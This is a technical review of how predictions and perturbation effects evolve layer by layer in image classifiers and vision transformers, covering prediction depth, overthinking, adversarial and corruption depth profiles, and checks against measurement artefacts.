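Baldock and colleagues define the prediction depth of an image as the earliest layer at and after which all readouts agree with the network's final prediction. Layer 0 is the input. Misclassified images also have a prediction depth, because the readouts are compared with the network's own prediction rather than the correct label.

*When Do Models Actually Decide?* uses a different quantity, the decision layer. It is the first layer l whose label stays the same for k further layers:

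ŷ(l) = ŷ(l+1) = … = ŷ(l+k)

Here ŷ(l) is the label from the readout at layer l. With k = 2, three readouts in a row must match. The definition does not depend on anything after those layers, including the final prediction. If no layer qualifies, the convention is to assign the image to the last layer.

In this invented example, a network has readouts at layers 0 to 6, and its output agrees with the last one:

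| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean copy | fox | cat | cat | cat | cat | cat | cat |
| Noisy copy | fox | cat | cat | cat | dog | dog | dog |

For the noisy copy, the decision layer (k = 2) is layer 1, because "cat" holds at layers 1, 2 and 3. The prediction depth is 4, because "dog" holds from there to the end. The decision layer marks where the early prediction began, and the prediction depth shows that later layers changed it. For the clean copy, both values are 1, so the decision layer alone would show no effect of the noise.

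With k = 3, the noisy copy has no run of four matching labels, so its decision layer becomes 6. This means only that no earlier layer met the stricter condition, not that the prediction settled at layer 6.

The label changes at layer 4, but processing may have started to go wrong earlier. If the score for "cat" was far above the score for "dog" at layer 1 and barely above it at layer 3, a small change at layer 4 was enough to switch the label. Plotting the difference between the two scores alongside the labels would show this earlier decline. For nearest neighbours, the share of votes for each label can be used in place of the scores.

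Baldock and colleagues tested prediction depth on two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and VGG16, and on a network without convolutions, using four small-image datasets. Images whose predictions settled in earlier layers were more likely to be labeled correctly, and retrained networks more often gave them the same label. An image's prediction depth was also similar across random seeds and architectures, especially between the two convolutional networks.

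Baldock and colleagues also found that images with a small prediction depth had larger adversarial margins, so an attacker needed a larger perturbation to change their labels. This suggests that the readouts for a clean image give some indication of how fragile its label is. However, this is a correlation, and training affects it. When they deliberately reduced a network's output margin (the gap between its top scores), the predictions settled only in the last layers.

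After the top label settles, the remaining layers can still change the ranking of the other labels. *Looking Beyond the Top-1* found that in transformers, including vision models, the second-ranked label settles next, then the third, and so on. A perturbation could disturb that later ordering without affecting the prediction depth.

### Early agreement is usually wrong

*When Do Models Actually Decide?* placed readouts at 12 recording points in three ResNets, from the first convolution (point 0) to the final pooling (point 11). With k = 2, the mean decision layer was 7.40 for ResNet-18, 5.51 for ResNet-50 and 5.60 for ResNet-101. These averages depend heavily on k, as the results for ResNet-50 show:

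| k | Mean decision layer | Images with no qualifying layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.86 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 5.51 | 17.6% |
| 3 | 7.84 | 63.0% |
| 4 | 9.10 | 79.0% |

At k = 4, the 79% of images with no qualifying layer all count as 11. They contribute 8.69 of the 9.10 mean, so the mean hardly describes the images that did settle.

Even at k = 2, the mean obscures two separate groups of images. In ResNet-50, about 39% of images had their decision layer at one of the first four points, and another large group had it at point 9. The abstract of *When Do Models Actually Decide?* gives the share of images in the early group as 39–43% for the two deeper ResNets, but the figures in the supplement add up to 38.6% for ResNet-50 and 33.3% for ResNet-101.

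About 97% of the labels in ResNet-50's early group were wrong, so early agreement isn't evidence that the network processed easy images efficiently. The readouts there were very weak. Papernotes' *When Do Models Actually Decide?*, a summary of the paper, lists a probe accuracy of 0.6% at point 0 and 4.9% at point 8, then 46.7% at point 9 and about 74% at the end. Guessing would give 0.1%.

The weak probes probably agree because their inputs are nearly the same, and probes trained on similar inputs often make the same mistake. Between points 0 and 1, the network only normalizes, sets negative values to zero and pools. When the CVPR paper also required the stable label to be correct, fewer than 8% of images qualified before point 9. Stopping the network at the decision layer would have cut its accuracy from 76% to 35%.

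In ResNet-50, the readout's label changed an average of 6.56 times over the 11 transitions on ordinary validation images. A depth profile of label changes therefore needs a benign reference, as a profile of distances does. The same plot should show each readout's accuracy, because if two neighbouring readouts are each right 5% of the time, a disagreement between them is weak evidence about the network.

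### Correct readouts before a wrong answer

Sometimes an intermediate readout gives the correct label but the network's final output is wrong. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) call this overthinking, a term they also use for the harmless case where the output is correct and the later layers were unnecessary. They attached six classifiers to each of four convolutional networks, at points between 15% and 90% of the total computation. At least one of these classifiers was right in up to about half of a network's errors on natural images.

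That share is hard to judge without a baseline, because six classifiers have six chances to be right. Six independent random guesses would include the right label 47% of the time on a ten-class dataset such as CIFAR-10, but only 3% of the time on Tiny ImageNet, another of the datasets, which has 200 classes. These figures are not exact corrections, because the classifiers were neither random nor independent, but the gap between them is a reason not to compare the share directly across datasets.

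A network that overthinks can still be more accurate with its last layers than without them. Kaya and colleagues' ResNet-56 reached 53.9% accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, while its best intermediate classifier reached 50.1%. The later layers made some correct answers wrong but corrected a larger number of wrong ones. VGG-16 was an exception, with 59.3% at the last intermediate classifier and 58.6% at the output.

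These figures come from classifiers trained with the original weights frozen. Kaya and colleagues also trained whole networks together with their intermediate classifiers, which made the classifiers more accurate. The frozen version is the right one for diagnosis, because joint training changes the network and the readouts would come from a different model than the one being diagnosed.

For corrupted images, the overthinking pattern can help locate where processing breaks down. If the clean copy gets the right label and the noisy copy has correct readouts up to layer 3, the information needed to identify the class probably survived until then. If the clean copy has correct readouts from layer 1 but the noisy copy never does, the damage probably came earlier. Kaya and colleagues found late damage in networks with a backdoor, a flaw planted during training that causes errors whenever a certain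 pattern appears in the image. Accuracy on images with the pattern was 12% at the output, but stopping at a confident intermediate classifier raised it to 84%. They also used disagreement between the classifiers as a score for predicting errors, an idea that later error detectors develop further.

### What corruption does to the sequence

Under mild corruption, the mean decision layer at k = 2 rose by 0.71 recording points in ResNet-50 and by 0.27 in ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network, but by only 0.01 in ViT-Base, according to Papernotes. A small share of images could account for nearly all of the rise in ResNet-50. If 7% of images went from point 1 to having no qualifying layer, which counts as 11, the mean would rise by 0.7 even if every other image stayed the same. In ViT-Base, some images could have settled later and others earlier, leaving the mean almost unchanged.

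Gao and colleagues instead studied what changes in the same kind of transformer when it becomes more robust. They used no adversarial perturbations in the sense used here, despite the title of their paper. They fine-tuned separate copies of ViT-Base on 10,000 images with Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise at one of three strengths. After training on the strongest blur, accuracy on new blurred images rose from 64.9% to 75.3%. Training on one type of corruption barely changed accuracy on the other.

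With the logit lens applied to the class token, all the models gave the correct class about the same probability in the early blocks. In the middle to late blocks, the models trained on the strongest corruption gave it a higher probability than the others did. In these models, the correct class also first ranked top at an earlier block than in the original model, and the difference was larger for blur than for noise.

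The block of first appearance differs from both the prediction depth and the decision layer. In the worked example, "cat" first appears at layer 1 in both copies, although the noisy copy is finally classified as "dog". Gao and colleagues also averaged only over images for which the correct class ranked first at some block. A more robust model usually has more such images, so the two models' averages cover different sets of images. The extra images are presumably harder, which would tend to make the fine-tuned model look slower, so this problem probably doesn't explain the result. Comparing only images that qualify in both models would show whether it does.

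Their study also includes a similarity measure that did not reflect an improvement in accuracy. They applied a sparse autoencoder to the next-to-last block. This is a separate network that represents activations using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The cosine similarities between clean and blurred patches were distributed almost identically in the original model and the model trained on the strongest blur, despite the gain of about ten points in accuracy. One possible reason is that these similarities came from patch vectors, while the head receives only the class token.

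Fedzechkina and colleagues counted label changes in three vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. They asked each model whether a named object was present and used the tuned lens to read "yes" or "no" at each layer. On average, the answer switched between neighbouring layers more often as Gaussian noise, glass blur or motion blur got stronger. Under strong corruption, the probability of "yes" often stayed high in the middle layers and fell only towards the end.

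All of these layers belong to the language model, which receives the image after a separate vision encoder has processed it. The switches therefore don't show whether the encoder made an error, or where. They may also occur partly because noise brings the probability of "yes" close to 50%, where a small fluctuation that wouldn't matter at 95% can change the answer. Uncorrupted images in which the object was less prominent also produced more switches, so the count seems to rise with difficulty in general.

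### Readable labels that are not robust

A probe can succeed by using something that only correlates with the right answer. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested for this in 25 pretrained vision transformers. It used linear probes at every layer to predict, from a single patch's vector, whether that patch belonged to the foreground object or the background. This task is simpler than naming the object, but the same problem can affect any probe.

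The training images were photographs with a single dominant object. The probes then had to classify patches, without further training, in images that lacked the usual cues. In some of these images, random textures or colours replaced the contents of both regions. Others contained artificial shapes, with sizes and positions chosen so that guessing the centre of the image would not work well.

On photographs, probes on early layers did fairly well, and accuracy peaked around the middle of the network. On the controlled images, the early-layer probes fell to about chance. They had evidently relied on features that often accompany foreground objects in photographs but don't reliably identify them. Probes on the best layers lost much less accuracy, and in several models random textures caused no drop.

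A profile based only on photographs would thus have placed usable foreground information several layers too early. Class labels could be misleading in the same way. A probe might predict "fish" at an early layer because the image is mostly blue, then drop that label at a later layer that responds to the actual shape. This would look like instability or overthinking, although the early label was based only on color. To check for this, researchers can keep the probe fixed and test it on images with swapped backgrounds or textures.

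However, a failed transfer doesn't prove that the information is missing. In the figure-ground study, new probes trained directly on the controlled images did much better on several shape cues, including symmetry. The layers contained those cues, but the probes trained on photographs had not picked them up.

Even a robust readout may reflect information that the network doesn't use for its answer. Fedzechkina and colleagues make this point about probes in general, and the figure-ground study draws no conclusions about how foreground information affects the rest of the network. In the worked example, "cat" might be readable at layers 1 to 3 from activations that don't influence the output. Activation patching can test whether those activations affect the output.

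## Where instability appears in convolutional networks and transformers

In published depth profiles, vision networks become unstable at different places. The change caused by a perturbation can grow fastest in the first stage, the last convolutional stage or the final classifier, depending on the network, the dataset and the perturbation. The result also depends on how the change is measured. Two groups attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and one found the steepest growth at the same step where the other found a drop.

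### Attacks on ResNets and VGGs

The broadest comparison is the paired-input experiment in *A Few Large Shifts*. Yun and colleagues tested ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and two older convolutional networks without residual connections, VGG-11 and VGG-13, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, for 12 combinations in total. They recorded activations after each stage, from the pixels to the label scores, which gave eight transitions for each ResNet and seven for each VGG.

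They used four attacks, each of which could change a pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255. The attacks were the fast gradient sign method; the Carlini–Wagner attack; projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats a gradient step many times; and AutoAttack, which combines four attacks.

At least one growth factor, measured here in squared change per dimension, exceeded its benign bound in 3.57% of harmless pairs and 87.51% of attacked ones. Under attack, the largest factor averaged 70.17% of the sum of all factors. If all factors were equal, each would make up 12.5% of the sum in a ResNet and 14% in a VGG.

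| Dataset | Networks | Attacked pairs above a bound | Share of the largest factor | Usual location of the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 97.5%, 89.8% | 89.9%, 75.8% | Embedding to logits |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-11, VGG-13 | 95.8%, 96.8% | 67.0%, 62.7% | Embedding to logits |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 83.5%, 84.1% | 59.8%, 50.8% | Third to fourth stage |
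| CIFAR-100 | VGG-11, VGG-13 | 82.3%, 83.9% | 79.6%, 77.6% | Fourth to fifth stage |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 84.6%, 86.2% | 75.7%, 71.4% | Third to fourth stage |
| ImageNet | VGG-11, VGG-13 | 84.1%, 81.6% | 53.2%, 78.4% | Input to first stage |

The embedding is the final classifier's input vector. The last convolutional stage is the fourth in a ResNet and the fifth in a VGG. On the two CIFAR datasets, instability peaks in the same part of the network for ResNets and VGGs, so the dataset seems to matter more than the architecture. But on ImageNet, the two architectures peak at opposite ends of the network.

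In an older account of adversarial examples, a small error grows a little at every layer until it is large enough to change the label. A 70% share for one transition doesn't rule this out, because Yun and colleagues add the growth factors, which multiply along the network. Suppose seven of a ResNet's eight factors are 2 and the other is 33. The large factor makes up 70% of the sum, but the seven small ones multiply to 128, so together they contribute more to the total growth. The experiment therefore shows that one transition usually stands out, but not that the remaining growth is unimportant.

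The table shows where the raw factor was largest, before comparison with the benign bounds, so these aren't necessarily the transitions that went furthest out of range. The concentration figures cover only attacks, so it's unclear how much lower they would be for harmless changes.

The rates also varied by attack. PGD exceeded a bound in 99.9% of pairs, the fast gradient sign method in 93.9%, AutoAttack in 79.8% and Carlini–Wagner in 76.4%. AutoAttack's rate is surprising because it is generally a stronger attack than PGD. It is probably lower because AutoAttack in its standard form doesn't alter images that the network already misclassifies, and an unaltered image has no change to amplify. On the four ImageNet networks, the lowest rate for any single attack was between 68% and 73%, about the usual accuracy of these networks on clean images. If this explanation is right, the overall figure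 of 87.51% understates how often altered images exceed a bound.

### The peak at the logits on CIFAR-10

The squared measure divides by the number of logits, which is 10 for CIFAR-10 networks and 1,000 for ImageNet networks. This could explain part of the difference in where the networks peak, although Yun and colleagues did not test it.

Dividing by the number of logits does not affect the comparison if an attack moves all the logits by similar amounts, because the average is then the same for 10 logits as for 1,000. But an attack may mainly lower the score of the correct label and raise that of one wrong label. Suppose these two scores each move by 5 and every other score moves by 0.5. The squared change per dimension is 5.2 with 10 logits (CIFAR-10), 0.75 with 100 and 0.30 with 1,000 (ImageNet). The measured change is therefore 17 times larger on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, even though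 the two scores that decide the label moved equally far.

This argument doesn't apply to the peak at the last convolutional stage of the ResNets. In a ResNet-18, each new stage has half as many activations as the one before, so the number of dimensions affects growth equally from each stage to the next. The stages could still differ in the typical size of their activations, which the squared measure doesn't correct for.

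The choice of units can also affect the results for the ImageNet VGGs, whose largest growth factor is at the input. Many image pipelines divide pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1 by a standard deviation of about 0.225 before the first layer. Measured after that division, the squared change at the input is about 20 times larger, and the first growth factor is about 20 times smaller. The units affect ResNets in the same way, so they alone don't explain why only the VGGs peak at the input. The original VGG design has no batch normalization to keep the activations on a standard scale. If Yun and colleagues used that version, its first-stage activations may simply be large.

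Steinberg and Munro found a drop at their eighth recording point, between the 512 pooled values and the 10 logits. But Yun and colleagues found the largest growth at this step, using the same architecture and dataset.

The attacks and the training differed, but the results probably differ mainly because of the normalization. Steinberg and Munro divided by the average distance between the activations of clean images, which is large at the logits because a trained classifier's logits differ a lot between classes. Yun and colleagues divided by the number of dimensions, which falls from 512 to 10 at the logits. Both results could describe the same activations, since an attack can move the logits a lot per dimension and still move them less than replacing the image would.

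Steinberg and Munro's plots also show that different attacks on the same network can have different profiles. The basic iterative method, which repeats the fast gradient sign step in smaller moves, produced the smoothest rise. The single-step version jumped clearly just after the logits, between points 8 and 9. The Carlini–Wagner attack changed the intermediate layers least and jumped at the end, between point 9 and point 10, which records only the predicted class. An attack that searches for the smallest change that will switch the label can stop once the wrong label is barely ahead, so the scores may hardly move before the switch.

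The peak at point 10 is partly due to leaving out the failed attacks. The predicted class differs in every remaining pair, so the distance at point 10 is the same for all of them. Including the failed attacks would lower the average.

*Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE* (2024) found differences between clean and attacked representations before the last convolutional layer, which supports the view that attacks have effects before the classifier. However, it tested only one pretrained model per architecture, and attempts to retrain a wide ResNet did not reproduce the pretrained model's results. How a network is trained may therefore affect its layer-by-layer profile, and a single model doesn't establish what is typical of its architecture.

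### Noise and fog in convolutional networks

Instability profiles under corruptions need not match those under attacks, because only attacks use the network's own gradients. Yang and colleagues measured a pretrained ResNet-18 under Gaussian noise and fog. They called a feature robust if its gain, the change in the feature relative to the change in the image, was below a threshold γ. The share of robust features was high in the shallowest part of the network, lower in the part up to depth 5, and lower still in the part up to depth 9. The decline was sharpest for strict thresholds. Other corruptions gave similar results.

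Yang and colleagues suggest that deeper features are more sensitive to changes in overall structure because they cover more of the image. This would make sense for fog, which alters contrast across the whole scene. It is less obvious for noise, because a feature that covers more pixels can also average out more of the noise. Using the same threshold, γ, at every depth may also contribute to the decline. If deep activations vary over a wider range, fewer of them will stay below γ, even when their relative change is no larger.

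*Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers* (2022) found that Gaussian noise fed into ResNet-50 became weaker with depth, as measured by the normalized size of the resulting features. This size tended to fall where the network shrinks its feature maps and stayed about level in the ordinary convolution blocks between those points. The drop is plausible because each value in a smaller map combines several positions, and independent noise at those positions partly cancels.

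The two results may not conflict, because the inputs seem to differ. Yang and colleagues compared a photograph with a noisy copy of it, while the 2022 work describes its input as noise drawn from a standard normal distribution. A network that suppresses pure noise can still be sensitive to noise on a photograph. For example, noise that slightly weakens an edge in the photograph may reduce the response of a feature that depends on that edge, whereas pure noise contains no edge to weaken. Running both tests on one network would show how much the difference in inputs matters.

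*The Shape of Noise* proposes a more systematic comparison using the Perturbation Evaluation Framework, which separates a model's response to a corrupted input into contributions from its layers. It reports that different architectures have distinct patterns of amplification and suppression, and it uses these patterns to decide where to stabilize a network. The claim about architecture fits the ImageNet results of Yun and colleagues, who found that instability peaked at one end of the network in ResNets and at the other end in VGGs, although they tested attacks rather than corruptions.

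### Vision transformers under attack

In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed profile of an attacked vision transformer. They used a ViT-Base with 12 blocks and 500 ImageNet images, five from each of 100 classes. They adjusted each image slightly until its class token nearly matched that of a randomly chosen target image, then measured the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked class tokens at every block.

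- In blocks 0 to 2, the two class tokens were still very similar.
- In blocks 3 to 8, they gradually diverged.
- In blocks 9 to 11, their similarity dropped sharply, and the attacked token became more like the target's.

The late drop is partly due to the attack's goal, which was to make the final class token match the target's and so required a large change at the end. The profile shows that the attack achieved this without a large change in the early blocks, but not whether an attack with another goal, or a corruption such as noise, would also have its largest effect in the last three blocks. Cosine similarity also understates small changes, which flattens the early part of the profile.

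Islam and colleagues also measured the patch vectors at three places in each block. In the first three blocks, 80–100% of the vectors had a similarity between 0.8 and 1.0 at all three places. The output of the small network that processes each vector separately diverged most in the middle blocks, while the attention output diverged most in the last blocks. The sum after the residual connection stayed more similar throughout, so measuring only the attention output would understate the stability of the vectors that pass between the late blocks.

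In a separate test, they ranked individual units by activation times gradient, an estimate of how much each unit affects the output. They then measured what share of the top 2% of units for the attacked image was not in the top 2% for the clean one. This share was low in the early blocks, peaked at 60–70% in the late blocks, and fell sharply in the last one. The class tokens had low similarity in that last block, even though the two images depended on more of the same units there than in the blocks just before it. The two measures could therefore lead to different choices of the worst block.

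Lemarchant and colleagues found almost the reverse pattern for the attention step when they attacked ViT-Small and T2T-ViT, a variant that divides the image into tokens gradually. The outputs of the attention heads were very stable. Even the largest perturbations visibly affected only the first layer of ViT-Small and the first two layers of T2T-ViT.

Lemarchant and colleagues used CKA to calculate how similar each layer was to every other layer, once for clean images and once for attacked images, and then took the difference between the two sets of similarities. They did not compare clean representations with attacked ones directly. If an attack changes all the layers in a consistent way, their similarity to each other may not change. The result therefore doesn't contradict the late divergence that Islam and colleagues measured, and it is weak evidence that the later attention steps resist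 attack.

### Vision transformers under corruption

*Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers* gives an early comparison of how noise fades in convolutional networks and transformers. With Gaussian noise as input, the normalized size of the features decreased rapidly over the blocks of a ViT-Small, and even more clearly in a fully attentional network, a transformer introduced in the same paper. The ResNet-50 suppressed less of the noise by the end.

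In the transformers, the noise decreased as the tokens formed groups. The number of large eigenvalues in the token similarity matrix, which roughly indicates the number of groups, fell along with the noise. This may be because attention averages similar patches, which removes some of their independent noise. However, the correlation doesn't show that grouping caused the decrease.

Gao and colleagues measured the attention weights in a ViT-Base under blur and Gaussian noise. They computed the entropy of each token's weights, which is zero if the token attends to only one token and about 5.3 if it attends equally to all 197. Compared with clean images, corrupted images produced more concentrated attention in the early blocks and more spread-out attention in later ones. Around blocks 2 to 5, the difference in entropy between noisy and clean images was larger in the original model than in the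 fine-tuned models, but the models were closer in later blocks.

The average difference in entropy changes sign between the early and late blocks, so it passes through zero at a depth where attention may still go to the wrong patches. A token can move all its attention from a dog's head to the grass without changing the entropy of that attention. Gao and colleagues' entropy profile shows that corruption affects attention differently at different depths, but the block where the difference is smallest isn't necessarily the most stable one.

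*On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues, 2026) separated the changes that all images have in common from those specific to one patch. It studied the vision encoders of three models that answer questions about images: Qwen2.5-VL-3B, InternVL3-2B and Ovis2-4B. Applying the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at the highest severity lowered the models' accuracy by 12.3, 8.1 and 10.4 percentage points respectively on a test of 765 questions about real-world scenes.

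Let δ_it be the change in token t of image i at one layer, for N images with T tokens each. Every such change is the sum of four parts:

δ_it = μ + (μ_t − μ) + (m_i − μ) + r_it

Here μ is the average change over all tokens and images, μ_t is the average at position t, and m_i is the average within image i. The remainder r_it is specific to one token in one image. The four parts are orthogonal when summed over all tokens and images, so their squared lengths add up exactly:

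Σ‖δ_it‖² = NT‖μ‖² + N Σ‖μ_t − μ‖² + T Σ‖m_i − μ‖² + Σ‖r_it‖²

In a small example, two images have two tokens each, with one number per token. The tokens change by 2 and 0 in the first image and by 0 and 2 in the second. The average change is 1 overall, for each position, and for each image. The total squared change is 8, of which 4 comes from the common shift and 4 from the remainders. If the tokens are averaged first, both images change by 1, and the whole change appears to be common.

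Piórczyński and colleagues found this effect in all three encoders. The token-specific remainder was the largest part at every layer they measured, but after they averaged the tokens of each image, the common shift was the largest part almost everywhere. The same corruption can thus look like a uniform shift when tokens are averaged and like thousands of unrelated changes when they are measured individually.

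In these encoders, two layers with equal relative change could have different proportions of common and token-specific change, which a depth profile of the total change would not show. The difference matters because only the common part is the same for every image. Plotting the four parts separately requires no additional forward passes, since they all come from the same recorded differences.

### Layer measures without a changed image

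Some recent work uses terms such as "phases", "instability" or "smoothness" for properties measured on unchanged images. These measurements can help interpret a depth profile, but they don't replace it.

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers*, measured how similar the tokens of one image are to each other at each layer of ViT-Small, ViT-Base and ViT-Large. The similarity went through three phases:

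- **Cliff:** Similarity drops at the first layers. In ViT-Base, adding the position embeddings lowers it from 0.021 to −0.005.
- **Plateau:** Similarity stays near zero through the middle layers, while the tokens carry different information.
- **Climb:** Similarity rises again in about the last three or four layers, where images of the same class also become more alike.

The initial drop seems to be necessary. When Krishna Kumar varied the strength of the position embeddings, accuracy was highest at about the normal strength and fell to near chance when they were removed. The boundaries between the phases are less clear. Krishna Kumar counts 6 layers with near-zero similarity in ViT-Small, 12 in ViT-Base and 14 in ViT-Large. ViT-Base has only 12 blocks, so a 12-layer plateau leaves almost no layers for a climb.

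None of the phases is a measure of how the network responds to a changed image. If fog adds the same vector to every token, each token moves, but the similarities can stay the same after centering. Large changes between layers can also occur without any corruption, as the cliff does on a clean photograph. Testing whether the climb is a sensitive phase would require running pairs of clean and corrupted images through the same layers and checking whether relative change rises there too.

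The name "Layer Instability Index" is more likely to cause confusion. In *Energy Landscape-Aware Vision Transformers*, Xia and Jiang (2025) base the index on the softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights that sum to 1. The index combines how a layer's softmax operates with how much this varies. They use it to find layers that settle early, then freeze or skip those layers to reduce the computation needed for training.

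A layer could have a low index and still pass on a corruption in full. If its attention weights are identical for the clean and noisy copies, it mixes the tokens in the same proportions, but the noisy copy's tokens are still noisy. A layer could also have a high index because its attention differs from one photograph to the next, which the task may require. Anyone using Xia and Jiang's index to look for fragile layers would therefore first need to compare it with measurements on pairs of clean and corrupted images.

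*Is Smoothness the Key to Robustness?* (2024) summarizes the geometric structure of the representations at each layer and measures how much it changes from one layer to the next. The structure changed more in ResNets than in vision transformers, and less evenly. The small and base transformers were also generally more accurate than the ResNets under the five corruptions tested. This links smooth processing to robustness, but the few models compared differ in many other ways, so the result can't separate the effect of smoothness from that of attention.

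### Early and late in the two architectures

*Is Smoothness the Key to Robustness?* compares models of different depth by rescaling each network's depth to run from 0 to 1. This is convenient for plotting, but two networks may have very different representations at their halfway points.

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) used CKA to compare the layers of ResNets and vision transformers on the same images. The lower half of the ResNet resembled a smaller group of the lowest transformer layers, and the upper half resembled roughly the next third of the transformer. The highest transformer layers did not closely resemble any part of the ResNet.

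By this comparison, a jump in the last stage of a ResNet corresponds more closely to one around the middle of a transformer than to one at its end. The sharp drop in blocks 9 to 11 that Islam and colleagues found may have no counterpart among the convolutional stages. Late layers in the two architectures therefore don't necessarily do the same kind of processing.

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* found that a transformer's lower and higher layers are quite similar, while a ResNet's representations change in clear stages, so a ResNet's stage boundaries are a natural place to look for a change in the profile. In a transformer, all the blocks have the same design and size, so a sudden jump in the profile can't come from a change in dimensions.

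Block numbers aren't a reliable way to compare depth, even between transformers. At layer 8, Krishna Kumar's probes on the class token were 60.4% accurate in ViT-Base but only 28.9% accurate in ViT-Large. ViT-Base reached a balance between class information and the original patch content at layer 8 of 12, and ViT-Large reached the same balance at about layer 18 of 24. These layers are at 67% and about 75% of total depth, so relative depth works better for comparing these two models than for comparing a transformer with a ResNet.

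Training can also affect how representations change with depth, even in networks with the same block design. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) correlated the representations at every pair of layers, averaged over 5,000 images. Representations changed more smoothly across the middle layers of DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, than across those of a transformer trained to classify.

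A depth profile can include a second horizontal scale to make different networks easier to compare. One candidate is the accuracy of a readout on clean images, which shows how far each network has progressed towards the label. If instability rises at around 50% readout accuracy in both a ResNet and a transformer, that similarity would be hard to see in a plot by layer number. The scale doesn't work where accuracy hardly changes, as in the first eight or so recording points of ResNet-50, so the plot should also keep the layer number.

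### Four shapes of profile

Most of these results resemble one of four shapes, or a mixture of them. The following values of relative change are invented to show the differences:

| Shape | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 | Point 5 | Point 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early jump that persists | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Early jump that fades | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
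| Steady growth | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Late jump | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.40 |

Three of the four end at 0.40, so the last layer alone can't distinguish them. Averaging over all points doesn't work well either, because the early jump that fades averages 0.19 and steady growth averages 0.18.

*Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) gives a numerical rule for classifying how language models process text with typos and similar errors. The rule uses the cosine distance between clean and noisy representations at each layer. It combines the slope of this distance across layers with the recovery rate, which is the distance at the first layer minus the distance at the last, divided by the distance at the first. A high recovery rate with a flat or falling slope is "spike-and-suppress", and a recovery rate near zero with a rising slope is "late-accumulation".

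The rule needs some changes for images. The slope barely separates the two shapes one would most want to tell apart. In the invented profiles, it is 0.050 per point for the early jump that persists and 0.052 for the late jump. The recovery rate fails for the early jump that fades, because the original formula starts from the first recording point, where the change is still small. That formula gives −0.2, which would mean no recovery. Starting from the peak gives (0.40 − 0.06) / 0.40, or 85%.

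Three other numbers distinguish the shapes better: where the largest growth factor occurs, its share of the sum of factors, and how much of the peak disappears by the end.

| Shape | Largest growth factor | Its share of the sum | Recovery from the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early jump that persists | 8.0, points 1 to 2 | 67% | 5% |
| Early jump that fades | 8.0, points 1 to 2 | 76% | 85% |
| Steady growth | 1.6, points 1 to 2 | 21% | 0% |
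| Late jump | 5.7, points 5 to 6 | 57% | 0% |

If all five transitions had equal factors, the share would be 20%. The share for steady growth is 21%, so no transition stands out. Its factor from points 1 to 2 is the largest by only a small margin, so that location is not meaningful.

An early jump that persists would be consistent with a corruption damaging early features that later layers cannot restore. The ImageNet VGGs have the early jump, with their largest factor between the input and the first stage. The location of the largest factor isn't enough to tell whether the jump persists, because the later factors could be above or below 1.

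The noise response in the 2022 comparison most resembles an early jump that fades, although the comparison mainly shows the fading. The transformers suppressed the noise over successive blocks, while ResNet-50 suppressed it mainly where it shrank its feature maps. An early jump may be harmless if later layers remove it before it affects the label.

Steady growth matches the older account, in which errors build up gradually. The basic iterative attack on ResNet-18 produced roughly this pattern, and the falling share of robust features that Yang and colleagues found is consistent with it. In ViT-Base, the class token's profile combined steady growth through the middle blocks with a late jump.

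Late jumps are common in the attack experiments. On CIFAR-100 and in the ImageNet ResNets, the largest factor was at the last convolutional stage. On CIFAR-10, it was at the logits, where the small number of dimensions may have exaggerated it. The Carlini–Wagner attack on ResNet-18 had the latest jump, changing the label while barely changing the intermediate layers.

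## Checking that a profile is not an artefact

A late jump in a depth profile may show how a trained network handles a corruption. It may also come from the architecture, from one particular training run, from the measure of change, or from averaging over images that behave differently. The four checks below test for these alternatives in turn. The second requires retraining the network and takes by far the longest, so it makes sense to start those runs early and do the other checks while they run.

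### An untrained copy of the network

Some effects of depth exist before a network has learned anything. Badger reconstructed images from the layers of an untrained ResNet-50, and the reconstructions got worse with depth. The third stage had over 369,000 values, more than the image's own 268,000 or so, so a lack of space doesn't explain the loss. Badger attributes it to steps such as pooling and setting negative values to zero, which make different images produce nearly the same values in later layers.

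To judge how close the matches were, Badger added slight noise to the original photograph and measured how far its representation moved. The reconstruction's representation was closer to the original's than the noisy copy's was, even where the reconstruction looked poor. A small distance in a deep layer can therefore mean that the network no longer distinguishes between two images. In a depth profile, this loss of distinction could look like an early jump that fades. If the change also fades in an untrained copy of the network, the suppression of the corruption is not due to training.

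Training sharpened the reconstructions from the early layers but not from the late ones. It also improved the early-layer reconstructions of a photograph of a Tesla coil, which is not an ImageNet class. But when Badger trained a ResNet-50 on 10,000 images of pure noise with random labels, the second and third stages gave less clear reconstructions than in the untrained network. Clarity evidently depends on what the network learned, not only on whether it was trained. Badger judged clarity mostly by eye, on a few images, and did not test transformers.

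This check plots the depth profile alongside one from a control, a network with the same architecture but random weights, run on the same image pairs. About five random copies will show how much the control varies. Batch normalization can spoil the control because common software starts the stored means at 0 and the stored variances at 1, so an untrained network in inference mode doesn't normalize at all. Passing some training images through in training mode, without updating the weights, fills in realistic values.

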